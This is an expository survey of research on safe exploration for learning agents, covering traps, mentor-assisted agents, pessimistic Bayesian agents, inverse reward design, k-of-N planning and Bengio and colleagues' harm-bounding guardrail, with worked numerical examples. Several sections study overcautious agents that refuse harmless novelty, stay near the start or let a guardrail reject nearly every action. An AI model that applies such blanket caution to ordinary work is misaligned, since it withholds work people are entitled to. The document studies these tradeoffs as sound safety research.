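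An agent gives up reward by exploring, even when nothing terrible can happen. Leike gives the example of a row of slot machines in which the first pays slightly less than 1, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If the first pays 0.99 and there are 100 others, an agent that stays with the first machine for 100 pulls loses 1 point compared with always playing the best machine. An agent that uses posterior sampling tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one, and loses about 50 points.

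The harm can be far greater if the environment contains traps, which are situations the agent can never leave. To be sure of eventually acting optimally, an agent has to look inside every trap in case it contains something valuable. Once it is in a trap with no reward, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as acting optimally from then on. Leike concludes, in wording that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested, that an agent in such a world either falls into a trap or fails to meet this standard of optimality. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions even when it believes they are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

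### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a single choice, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Leike credits an earlier version to Hutter and works out the loss. Over $m$ steps, with rewards of 1 per step in heaven and 0 in hell, an agent loses nothing if its action leads to heaven and $m$ points if it leads to hell. Tossing a coin gives an expected loss of $m/2$, whichever action leads to heaven. No exploration rule can do better, because the first exploratory step is irreversible.

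If leaving $\pi$ really did lead to hell, an agent with the dogmatic prior would be right to stay, and its experience while following $\pi$ would be exactly the same as if it didn't. So concluding that the agent is too cautious requires some assumption beyond the evidence.

Most learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because someone periodically resets it to the start. Plaut and colleagues point out that researchers make the same assumption less obviously when they compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. An agent stuck in a disastrous state then counts as a success, because it could do no better from there. Other researchers give the agent advance knowledge, such as a list of dangerous actions or a policy known to be safe. This works where the knowledge applies, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation is likely to lack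 it.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues instead give the agent a mentor. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, faces situations that never repeat exactly, and gets no resets. At each step it can ask the mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. The agent learns only from these demonstrations and never sees a reward. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own, when both start from the same place. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the regret nearly equals the number of steps.

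A demonstration is useful only if it carries over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore represent situations as points in $n$-dimensional space and assume "local generalisation". Suppose the agent copies what the mentor would do in a different situation, instead of what the mentor would do in the current one. The probabilities of what happens next then change by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, they suggest that a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, if the spots are otherwise alike.

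At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent searches its record of earlier requests for help for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, so that the learning algorithm has examples to learn from.

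For $T$ steps, both the regret and the number of requests grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The exponent is below 1, so the share of steps on which the agent needs help shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows, and so does its average regret.

As a rough calculation, take one dimension, a million steps and $L = 1$. The agent makes about 32,000 random requests, which limits the learning algorithm to about 32 disagreements with the mentor over the whole run. The agent acts on a disagreement only within a distance of 0.001 of a situation where the mentor did take that action, so each one adds at most 0.001 to the chance of disaster, and together they add about 0.032. A disaster could lose up to a million points, so the expected loss is about 32,000 points, or 3.2% of the maximum. For the average regret to shrink, the chance of disaster over the entire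 run has to shrink as $T$ grows, not just stay low at each step.

The guarantee weakens quickly with more dimensions. Over a million steps, the same formula gives requests on about 3% of steps with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. Reaching 1% would take a hundred million steps with one dimension and $10^{44}$ with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely better than constant supervision when there are many dimensions. They expect that some initial recorded data would help, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions.

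The method also requires a perfect measure of distance, in effect a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. If the measure makes a dangerous situation look familiar, as the density model did with night pictures from the new camera, the agent will not ask for help. The agent must also see its situation completely, and the mentor's policy must belong to a known and fairly simple class. Regret is measured against the mentor's own performance, so it is zero for an agent that follows its mentor into hell.

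Vanessa Kosoy had shown in 2019 that an agent can do better than its mentor in the long run, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Kosoy's result covers a finite number of situations and hypotheses, and its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of situations. (The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter also relies on a mentor.)

A mentor can keep the agent out of traps and can also end self-confirming avoidance, because the agent no longer chooses all its own data. Leike notes that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if the history comes from a policy that explores enough. If a mentor departs from $\pi$ and the rewards continue, this rules out the world in which any departure ends them. The dogmatic agent could still remain uncorrected if its prior gave most of its weight to a world that punishes only departures the agent chooses for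 itself.

### Abstaining outside a trusted region

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive, particularly if every one of a very large number of systems needs one. Liaw and Plaut therefore study an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, so the agent has a safe option from the start, which the Heaven or Hell problem does not offer. They also assume that acting earns a positive reward at the familiar centre, and that the reward changes smoothly:

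$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward for acting on input $x$, and $L$ is the most that this reward can change per unit of distance. Under these assumptions, acting once at a distance $d$ from the centre can lose at most $Ld$.

The two impossibility theorems from the opening section both use a reward that falls as fast as smoothness allows, $1 - L\lVert x \rVert$. For the theorem on the limits of caution, Liaw and Plaut compare it with a reward that equals 1 everywhere. An agent that encounters only distant inputs can distinguish the two rewards only by acting, so it faces the Heaven or Hell problem again.

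Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the centre. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of $T$, which is about 14 for a million inputs, so no single try near its edge can lose much more than $14L$ points. The algorithm divides the region into small cells and averages the rewards in each. It adds two margins to the average, one for chance and one for differences within the cell. It acts in a cell until this total falls below zero, after which it never acts there again.

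Inside the region, the agent is optimistic and acts until the evidence shows that acting is harmful. Outside the region, it always abstains, so it never learns whether abstaining was right. This avoidance is still self-confirming, but the designer has limited it to inputs where a mistake could be very harmful.

Leaving out constants, the bound on total regret is

$$(\ln T)^{n+1}\; T^{\,1-\frac{1}{n+2}} \;+\; q\,T,$$

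where $q$, which shrinks as the region grows, is the probability that an input falls outside the trusted region. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both terms grow more slowly than $T$. But an agent that never acts loses at most 1 point per input, so the bound promises nothing until it falls below $T$. Again without constants, the first term does so after about 24 million inputs when there is one dimension. With ten dimensions, it takes about $10^{390}$. An algorithm may do much better than its worst-case bound, but in high dimensions this one gives no practical assurance.

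The second term can also shrink very slowly. Suppose the chance that an input lies further out than $r$ is about $1/r$. With a million inputs, the agent abstains on about 7% of them because they fall outside the region. Halving that share takes a trillion inputs, because squaring the number of inputs $T$ only doubles the region's radius.

Liaw and Plaut list further limits. The inputs must come independently from one fixed distribution, and the algorithm needs to know $L$ and the amount of noise in the rewards. Their model also has no true traps. Any single loss is finite and stops mattering over a long enough run, whereas an agent in hell never gets out. Some systems, such as a car on a motorway, also have no safe way to abstain.

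### Timid mice

Animals face a version of this problem when they meet something new. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, *eLife*) models the behaviour of 26 mice from an earlier experiment by Akiti and colleagues. Each mouse encountered a new object in a familiar arena. The object was harmless and brought no reward. All the mice first approached cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Twelve "brave" mice went on to approach more confidently and later visited less often. Five "intermediate" mice also became confident but kept up their visits, while nine "timid" mice never moved on from the cautious approach.

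Shen and Dayan fitted a Bayes-adaptive model to each mouse. The simulated mouse begins with Beta priors on the danger that a predator will detect it, and the danger rises the longer it stays at the object. Curiosity draws it toward the object, but runs down during visits and recovers between them. The priors that fitted the brave mice were flexible and assigned low danger to long visits. After ten visits in one such simulation, the estimated danger was close to zero. The priors that fitted the timid mice were inflexible and assigned high danger. These simulated mice made only the shortest visits, which taught them little about longer ones, and their estimates had barely moved after ten visits. Their curiosity ran down before their beliefs changed, which Shen and Dayan call self-censoring.

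It is easier to escape than the dogmatic prior, because each safe visit lowers the estimated danger a little. The model therefore predicts that even the most timid mouse would eventually approach with confidence, but the experiment ended too soon to test this.

The fit also does not show that the priors caused the timidity. The model includes a risk attitude, which can make a simulated mouse concentrate on its worst possible outcomes, and a strong aversion to risk with a milder prior explained the timid mice about as well as a weaker aversion with a stronger prior. Of the two, only differences in priors could reproduce the full range of behaviour on their own. One reviewer, in the peer reviews *eLife* published with Shen and Dayan's work, argued that the behaviour was simple enough to have many explanations and that the model's internal states were only a hypothesis. Akiti and colleagues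 had explained the same data without any planning, by giving the mice different starting estimates of threat.

The simulations show that an artificial agent with high, inflexible priors about danger can stay timid for a long time in a harmless world. The mouse results are not evidence about which priors any particular AI system has, but they illustrate how hard it is to infer the cause of cautious behaviour. Shen and Dayan suggest testing the same animal in a series of environments, because the influence of a prior fades as the animal learns, while an aversion to risk remains after it has learned all it can.

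## Why uncertainty about the goal does not by itself make an agent cautious

Shen and Dayan could not tell whether a pessimistic prior or an aversion to risk kept the timid mice away from the object. In an artificial agent, the designer can set the prior and the risk aversion separately. This control matters most when the agent is unsure about its goal. The agents described so far took their rewards as given, but designers often write reward functions that leave out something important. One proposed remedy is to make the agent uncertain whether the written reward is the intended one, but that uncertainty alone may not change what the agent does.

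### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer whose robot must reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so whatever value the written reward happens to give lava is meaningless. The paper's method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, assuming that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind.

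The reward for a route is a weighted sum $w^\top \phi$, where the features $\phi$ count things like grass cells crossed and the weights $w$ say what each is worth. If the designer wrote the weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$, the probability that the intended weights are $w$ is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

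Here $P(w)$ is the prior, and $\tilde\phi$ is the average features of the robot's routes in training when it follows the written reward, so $w^\top\tilde\phi$ is the score of that behaviour if $w$ is what the designer meant. $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. In one of the approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, it acts as a count of imagined demonstrations. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Dividing by it means $w$ gains probability only if the written reward does well under $w$ compared with the alternatives.

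Suppose the designer could have written either of two rewards. The first sends the robot over ten dirt cells, and the second sends it over four dirt cells and two grass cells. The penalty is 1 point per dirt cell, and the intended penalty per grass cell is either 5 points or 1. If it is 5, the routes score $-10$ and $-14$; if it is 1, they score $-10$ and $-6$. The designer wrote the first reward. If the two grass penalties were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the penalty is 5 rises to 0.98 with $\beta = 1$, but only to 0.60 with $\beta = 0.1$.

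Neither route crosses lava, so lava's weight doesn't affect either score. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the posterior for it is the same as the prior, even though the robot has learned about grass.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of cells with a target. The training terrain was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test terrain was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

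In the simplest condition, the robot had a feature that identified lava, but the designer had never needed it when writing the reward. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but in the test one sensor's reading for lava matched grass and the other's matched the target. Two harder conditions had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer wanted to give $+1$ for the target, $+0.1$ for dirt and $-0.2$ for grass. In one of these conditions, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 observations of these terrains. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to identify the terrain and assigned the rewards based on its output.

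Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that followed the written reward literally. They avoided lava reliably in the simple conditions, and the results with the fitted linear reward were similar. The classifier made the task much harder for all the robots, because it was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target.

But the successful robots differed from the literal ones in two ways. They had a posterior over rewards, and they also planned for the worst case: they sampled sets of weights from the posterior and chose the route that did best under the least favourable ones. The experiment had no robot that used the posterior but averaged over it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that averaging would have thrown the uncertainty away, because

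$$\mathbb{E}[w^\top\phi] = \mathbb{E}[w]^\top\phi.$$

A robot that averages reward over the possible weights will plan exactly as if it were certain of the mean weights. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the same point in a comment on Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. Inverse reward design only makes the robot unsure about lava. Lava's expected reward is still zero, so the robot also needs risk-averse planning to avoid it.

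### Changing the rule or changing the belief

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step. A shortcut to the target takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes six steps over dirt. Lava is equally likely to be worth $+10$ or $-10$, so its average value is 0. The shortcut therefore scores $-4$ on average and the detour $-6$, so a robot that maximizes its average score walks over the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case scores the shortcut at $-14$ and takes the detour. If the possible values were $+1{,}000$ and $-1{,}000$, the first robot would still take the shortcut, because the average value of lava would still be 0.

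With a different prior, the averaging robot goes round too. For example, if $-10$ has a probability of 0.7, lava is worth $-4$ on average and the short cut scores $-8$. Because the short cut saves two points, the robot goes round only if the mean falls below $-2$, which happens when the probability of $-10$ exceeds 0.6.

A small chance of an enormous loss has the same effect. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. The agent maximises expected value. After a long run of high rewards it has little left to gain, so it avoids new situations that might bring $-L$. If it assigns a probability $q$ to receiving $-L$ from now on, its expected value is at most

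$$1 - (L+1)q,$$

and a mentor takes over whenever the expected value is $-1$ or less. With $L = 9$, any $q$ of 0.2 or more is enough to bring the mentor in, and with $L = 999$, any $q$ of 0.002 or more. For a large enough $L$, the agent's own planning is never the first to cause an event that a short program can recognise. Each extra bit in that program doubles the $L$ that the guarantee needs. The dogmatic prior also makes an agent cautious through fear of a huge loss, but it attaches the loss to leaving one particular policy instead of to novelty.

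Making an agent less certain about the value of a feature does not make it cautious about that feature if the average value stays near zero. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers an agent with two conflicting reward functions, which adopts a broader distribution over rewards and then maximises the expected reward. If the two sources value some feature at $+1$ and $-1$ and the agent trusts them equally, the average is 0, so the agent has no reason to seek the feature or to avoid it.

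Uncertainty does affect an averaging agent that can learn more before it acts. Suppose the robot can ask the designer what lava is worth. If the answer is $+10$, it takes the short cut and scores 6, and if the answer is $-10$, it goes round and scores $-6$. If both answers are equally likely, its average score is 0, compared with $-4$ for crossing without asking, so it should be willing to give up as many as 4 points for the answer. *Value Uncertainty*, a set of course notes, argues that an ideal planner would therefore explore safely, learning about the reward while avoiding anything catastrophic under any plausible reward function. The notes add that this argument can fail if the agent's model is wrong or its inference is only approximate. For example, if the robot's prior gives lava a 5% chance of being worth $-10$ and otherwise a value of 0, the answer is worth only 0.4 points. That robot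 will not give up a full point to ask, even if lava is deadly.

### Planning against the worst k of N

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) controls the decision rule with two numbers, $N$ and $k$. The method first trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict rewards from the same familiar data, starting each network from different random settings. The networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, so the ensemble serves as a rough posterior over reward functions. The planner then draws $N$ networks, finds the $k$ that give its current policy the lowest rewards, and adjusts the policy to raise its average reward across those $k$. It repeats this with fresh draws, 100 times in the image experiments.

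When $k = N$, the planner simply averages. When $k = 1$ and $N$ is large, it comes close to planning for the worst case. The lava cell shows how this works. With the 5% prior, the four settings that Mohammedalamen and colleagues used on images would value the cell as follows:

| Setting | Value given to the lava cell | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | −0.5 | short cut |
| 5-of-10 | −1.0 | short cut |
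| 1-of-10 | −4.0 | way round |
| 1-of-20 | −6.4 | way round |

A larger $N$ gives rare possibilities more influence when $k$ is 1. Ten draws include at least one harmful reward function 40% of the time, and twenty do 64% of the time.

In the first experiment, the system learned from 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0, and an eleventh action, "ask for help", always earned 0.25. The system then saw pictures of clothing and letters, with no further rewards. A single-network policy asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures. The 1-of-20 policy did so on 29% when the planner looked for the worst network across the whole collection, and on 89% when it looked separately for each picture. For letters, the 1-of-20 policy's figures were 6% and 68%. The letters it still treated as digits mostly looked like digits, such as "o" and "s".

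The system had to learn from its training data that asking for help was safe. The reward for asking was the same for every training image, so all the networks learned to predict 0.25 whatever the input, and they continued to agree on unfamiliar pictures. Learning this required enough data. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, networks trained on 1% of the digits had not learned that the reward for help was steady, and planning for bad cases did not make the system more cautious. With 10% of the digits, planning for bad cases did make it more cautious, and the effect was even stronger than with all the digits.

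The second task had no help action. The reward for naming digit $a$ was $a+1$ if correct and $-(a+2)/9$ if wrong, so a wrong "9" lost 11/9 and a wrong "0" lost only 2/9. A guess with one chance in ten of being right has an average reward of $-0.1$, whichever digit the system names. Averaging therefore gives no reason to prefer low digits, but on clothing pictures the 1-of-10 and 1-of-20 policies chose lower digits than the policies that averaged.

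A third task restored the help action, but a signal in the input showed whether help was available. Asking for help earned 1/20 if it was available and $-11/9$ if it was not. The policies that planned for bad cases asked much more often than the others when help was available. When it was not, they never asked and chose low digits instead.

The last task was a driving game on a grid. The car earned 1 point for each space it moved forward and lost 2 points for each space off the road. If it hit an obstacle, it lost points equal to twice its speed. Obstacles appeared only beside the road in training, but on the road in the test. Policies that averaged the networks' predictions almost always drove at full speed, while those that planned for worse cases drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some networks had extended the penalty for collisions beside the road to collisions on it, and planning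 for worse cases gave those networks more weight.

All the $k$-of-$N$ policies in a task used the same ensemble, and changing only the decision rule changed how cautious the system was. The Lavaland experiments lack this comparison. The tasks are small, though, and the method assumes that the planner knows what its actions will lead to and is unsure only about their rewards.

Caution also reduced the number of right answers on familiar digits. Averaging gave 99.4% right answers and 0.6% wrong ones. When the planner looked for the worst network for each image, the 1-of-20 policy gave 96.9% right answers and 0.3% wrong ones, losing nearly nine right answers for each error it avoided.

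### Harmless novelty and the lack of a safe option

Such a system can refuse good things merely because they are new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot might avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Suppose an unknown cell has a 95% chance of being worth $+1{,}000$ and a 5% chance of being worth $-10$. A strict worst-case planner avoids it. A 1-of-20 planner values the cell at about $+352$ and crosses it, because all twenty of its draws are favourable 36% of the time. Settings between the average and the worst case therefore reduce the problem, but they also allow some harmful novelties. Ebtekar and Cohen accept a similar limitation. Their agent cannot reach some harmless outcomes, including any that would require it to outperform its mentors in a new way.

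Some rules penalise uncertainty even when every possible outcome is good. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tested one that subtracts the variance of the possible rewards from their average. Take an option equally likely to be worth 0 or 20. Its average is 10 and its variance is 100, so the rule scores it at $-90$ and ranks it below a certain loss of 5. A worst-case planner would choose the uncertain option, because it is worth at least 0. Liampas warns that a large enough variance penalty could lead an agent to choose a harmful action just because its reward is certain. In experiments on a 12-by-12 grid, planners with heavy penalties for uncertainty tended to stay near the start.

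Liampas's agent asked which of several reward functions led to the best behaviour. Its risk-averse planner stopped losing reward once the answers left little doubt about the intended reward. However, the answers came from a program that knew the true reward, and real people would find such questions much harder.

In an unfamiliar place, every action may have an uncertain reward. A planner that picks the option with the best worst case can then choose differently depending on where the designer puts the zero point. Suppose option A is worth 5 under one plausible reward function and 4 under another, while option B is worth 3 under the first and 6 under the second. The worst case is 4 for A and 3 for B, so the planner picks A. If the designer instead measures every option by its gain over B, the worst case is $-2$ for A and 0 for B, so the planner picks B. With this kind of measure, the planner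 picks the reference option unless another option beats it under every plausible reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to choose a reference point to count as zero. If it is the starting position, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If it is the average features of the training routes, the robot tries to repeat what it did in training. The second choice worked best in their preliminary tests, and they attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. Neither choice is safe everywhere, because a car that meets something strange on a motorway can do harm by stopping or by carrying on as usual.

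Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands control to a mentor in such cases, which helps only if the mentor knows a safe action. Liaw and Plaut's agent has no mentor. It can discover harmless novelties inside its trusted region because it is optimistic there, though it makes some mistakes early on.

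## Planning for the worst among plausible world models

Mohammedalamen and colleagues' planner was uncertain about the rewards but not about the outcomes of its actions. In an unfamiliar place, an agent is usually uncertain about both. A delivery robot at a new door, for example, is uncertain about what is behind it and about the value of going through. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent therefore applies worst-case planning to complete world models instead of to rewards alone.

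### Choosing a policy and asking the mentor

Suppose the robot has four world models of the new door and can either go through it or take its usual route. Values run from 0 to 1, and all the numbers are invented.

| World model | Posterior weight | Value of the door | Value of the usual route | Chance of a fall at the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
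| C | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

The agent goes down the list, adding models until their combined weight exceeds the level of pessimism, $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.85$ it stops after A and B. The door's worst value under those models is 0.8, so the robot goes through. At $\beta = 0.95$ it has to include C, which lowers the worst value to 0.3, and the robot takes its usual route. An agent that averaged over all four models would value the door at 0.81 and go through.

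On its own, the robot with $\beta = 0.95$ would never learn what is behind the door. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor. The agent keeps a second posterior, over the policies the mentor might be following, and updates it whenever the mentor acts. At each step, the agent draws one mentor policy and one world model at random from its posteriors and calculates what that policy would earn in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

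Cohen and Hutter suggest, for example, a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Suppose the robot is sure that the mentor would use the door. The robot's own worst-case value is 0.6. It draws model A 60% of the time, calculates that the mentor would earn 0.3 more, and then defers with probability 0.15. It draws model B 30% of the time and then defers with probability 0.1. Under C and D the mentor would do worse, so the robot does not ask. Overall, it defers 12% of the time. If the mentor then goes through the door once without falling, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of A and B to just over 0.95, and the robot uses the door on its own from then on.

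Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking tends to zero. They assume that the true environment is among the agent's world models, that the mentor's real policy is among the candidates, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The main lemma shows that, in the long run, all the top-ranked models make nearly correct predictions about what the agent and mentor actually do, because a model whose predictions keep differing from the truth loses its weight. The worst-case value among these models is then close to the real value. The proof doesn't show how long this takes.

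The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. At any level of pessimism, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

### Events that have never happened

The main safety theorem is about unprecedented events. An event here is anything a program could detect from the history of actions, observations and rewards at the moment the agent acts, such as "the robot has just opened a door with a red sign". The theorem covers every event simple enough to compute. As $\beta$ approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent is never the first to cause such an event, meaning that either the mentor causes it first or it never happens.

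Write $\mu$ for the true environment and $E$ for the event. The proof uses a false world model, $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and pays zero for ever afterwards. (The dogmatic prior used a similar world, but gave it most of the weight.) If a program can simulate $\mu$ and can check for $E$, a slightly longer program can simulate $\mu_E$. So $\mu_E$ is also among the agent's world models and has some prior weight. Call the ratio of the two prior weights

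$$c = \frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)}.$$

As with the dogmatic prior, the ratio of the posterior weights also stays at $c$ until $E$ happens.

The agent leaves out models with a combined weight of less than $1-\beta$. If $\mu_E$ alone has more weight than that, the agent has to include it. Any policy that causes $E$ has a value of zero under $\mu_E$, so its worst-case value is zero. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers that policy. Otherwise, the mentor takes over. The agent itself does not cause $E$ in either case.

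This protection lasts as long as the posterior weight of $\mu$ stays above $(1-\beta)/c$. Misleading data could push it lower, but that is unlikely. When the data really come from $\mu$, the reciprocal of its posterior weight does not rise on average. Cohen and Hutter compare it to the price of a share. If the price had more than one chance in $k$ of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value, an investor could buy, wait for that price, and make a profit on average, which is impossible for a price that does not rise on average. So the chance that the weight of $\mu$ ever falls to $1/k$ of its prior value $w$ is at most $1/k$. Setting $w/k = (1-\beta)/c$ gives

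$$P(\text{the agent is the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

The proof doesn't depend on whether $E$ is harmful, so the designers don't have to define harm or list the events they fear. The mentor has to avoid causing a disaster but doesn't have to recognise one in advance. But the theorem covers only what happens at the moment of acting. To address a delayed disaster, the designers have to restate it as an event like "the robot takes an action that will probably lead to a fire", which is harder to compute and may be too complex for the theorem.

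### What the guarantee costs

Suppose that the truth has a prior weight of 0.01, that $c$ is $2^{-10}$, and that the designers accept a 5% chance of failure. Then

$$1-\beta \le 0.05 \times 0.01 \times 2^{-10} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{-7},$$

so $\beta$ must be about 0.9999995. The agent can ignore only one part in two million of its posterior.

If the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, $c = 2^{-10}$ belongs to an event that takes ten more bits to describe. Simpler events need less pessimism, and so does a better prior:

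| Prior weight of the truth, $w$ | Relative weight of the zero-paying model, $c$ | Level of pessimism needed | Share of the posterior the agent can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $2^{-20}$ | 0.9999999995 | 1 in 2 billion |
| 0.01 | $2^{-10}$ | 0.9999995 | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.5 | $2^{-10}$ | 0.99998 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 0.5 | $2^{-3}$ | 0.997 | 1 in 320 |

Ten bits is little more than one character of ordinary text. For an event such as a chemical leak, $c$ would probably be far smaller than any value in the table.

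Cohen and Hutter point out that designers can raise $w$ by letting the mentor act for a while first and using the resulting posterior as the agent's prior. This has a limited effect because the mentor's actions leave $c$ unchanged as long as they do not cause $E$. With $c = 2^{-10}$, the level has to be at least 0.99995 even if $w$ is close to 1.

However, one level of pessimism protects against all events with the same $c$ or a larger one, with a single 5% chance of failure for the whole collection. This is because the guarantee can fail only through a fall in the weight of $\mu$, which does not depend on $E$.

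### Bounding the chance of harm

Designers who can say what counts as harm can get a guarantee with less pessimism. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail, a separate check that rejects an agent's proposed action if the estimated chance of harm is above a threshold. The paper illustrates this with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee's highest estimate of harm is a safe upper limit because it can't be lower than that member's estimate. A vote wouldn't be as safe, since the member who is right may be outvoted.

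Real theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail needs a rule for who sits on the committee. It ranks theories (their word for world models) by posterior weight. The theory in place $n$ belongs to the plausible set if

$$P(\tau_n \mid h) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid h),$$

which means that it holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ lets in more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious.

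In the robot's table, $\alpha = 0.1$ includes only A and B, because C's probability of 0.08 is less than a tenth of the combined 0.98 for A, B and C. The highest chance of a fall under the included models is 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.05$, C is included and that figure rises to 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, D is included too and it rises to 0.9. The average over all four models, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.07. If the guardrail rejects any chance of a fall above 0.1, the robot can use the door under averaging or with $\alpha = 0.1$, but not with $\alpha = 0.05$ or $\alpha = 0.01$.

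The main proposition of Bengio and colleagues applies to data of any kind, including data whose distribution changes as the agent acts. Let $w$ again be the prior weight of the true theory $\tau^*$. If $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every proposed action,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \text{ in the plausible set}} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau).$$

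The proof uses the same share-price argument. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below $\delta w$. It therefore stays above $\alpha$, so the true theory remains in the plausible set, and the maximum chance of harm over that set is at least the true chance.

With $w = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0005. The guardrail can therefore ignore theories with weight below one in 2,000, while the pessimistic agent could ignore only those below one in two million. The two thresholds differ by the factor $c = 2^{-10}$. The guardrail does not need a zero-paying model for every event, because each theory already predicts harm. However, someone must supply data about what harm is, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

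If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can use a simpler rule. It multiplies each theory's weight by its predicted chance of harm and uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. For the door, theory C has the largest product, 0.04, so the guardrail would use C's prediction of 0.5. After enough data, the true theory has the largest weight, so any theory with a larger product must predict at least as high a chance of harm. The proposition doesn't specify how much data this takes.

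### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a "bandit", a choice among slot-machine arms. Each of the ten arms has a known list of ten zeros and ones. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both its list and a hidden list of the same length have a one. Each reward is this average plus random noise with a variance of 1. The agent starts with equal belief in all 1,024 possible hidden lists, learns from each reward, and tends to choose arms that it expects to give high rewards. But if a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

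The researchers ran 10,000 episodes, each lasting at most 25 steps and ending early if the guardrail rejected every arm. For comparison, they also tested a guardrail that used the plain average over the posterior and a "cheating" guardrail that used the true theory.

With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. This happened even at fairly high rejection thresholds, because the guardrail usually overestimated harm. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it seldom rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more reward this way up to a point, but the trend began to reverse at a rejection threshold of 0.1, because explosions ended so many episodes early. At middling values of $\alpha$, the results resembled those of plain averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both reward and explosions.

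Plain averaging prevented all explosions at low rejection thresholds but allowed many at higher ones. Even the cheating guardrail had a high rate of explosions at a threshold of 0.1. Risk accumulates over an episode even when each step's risk is limited, so a 10% chance of an explosion at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one.

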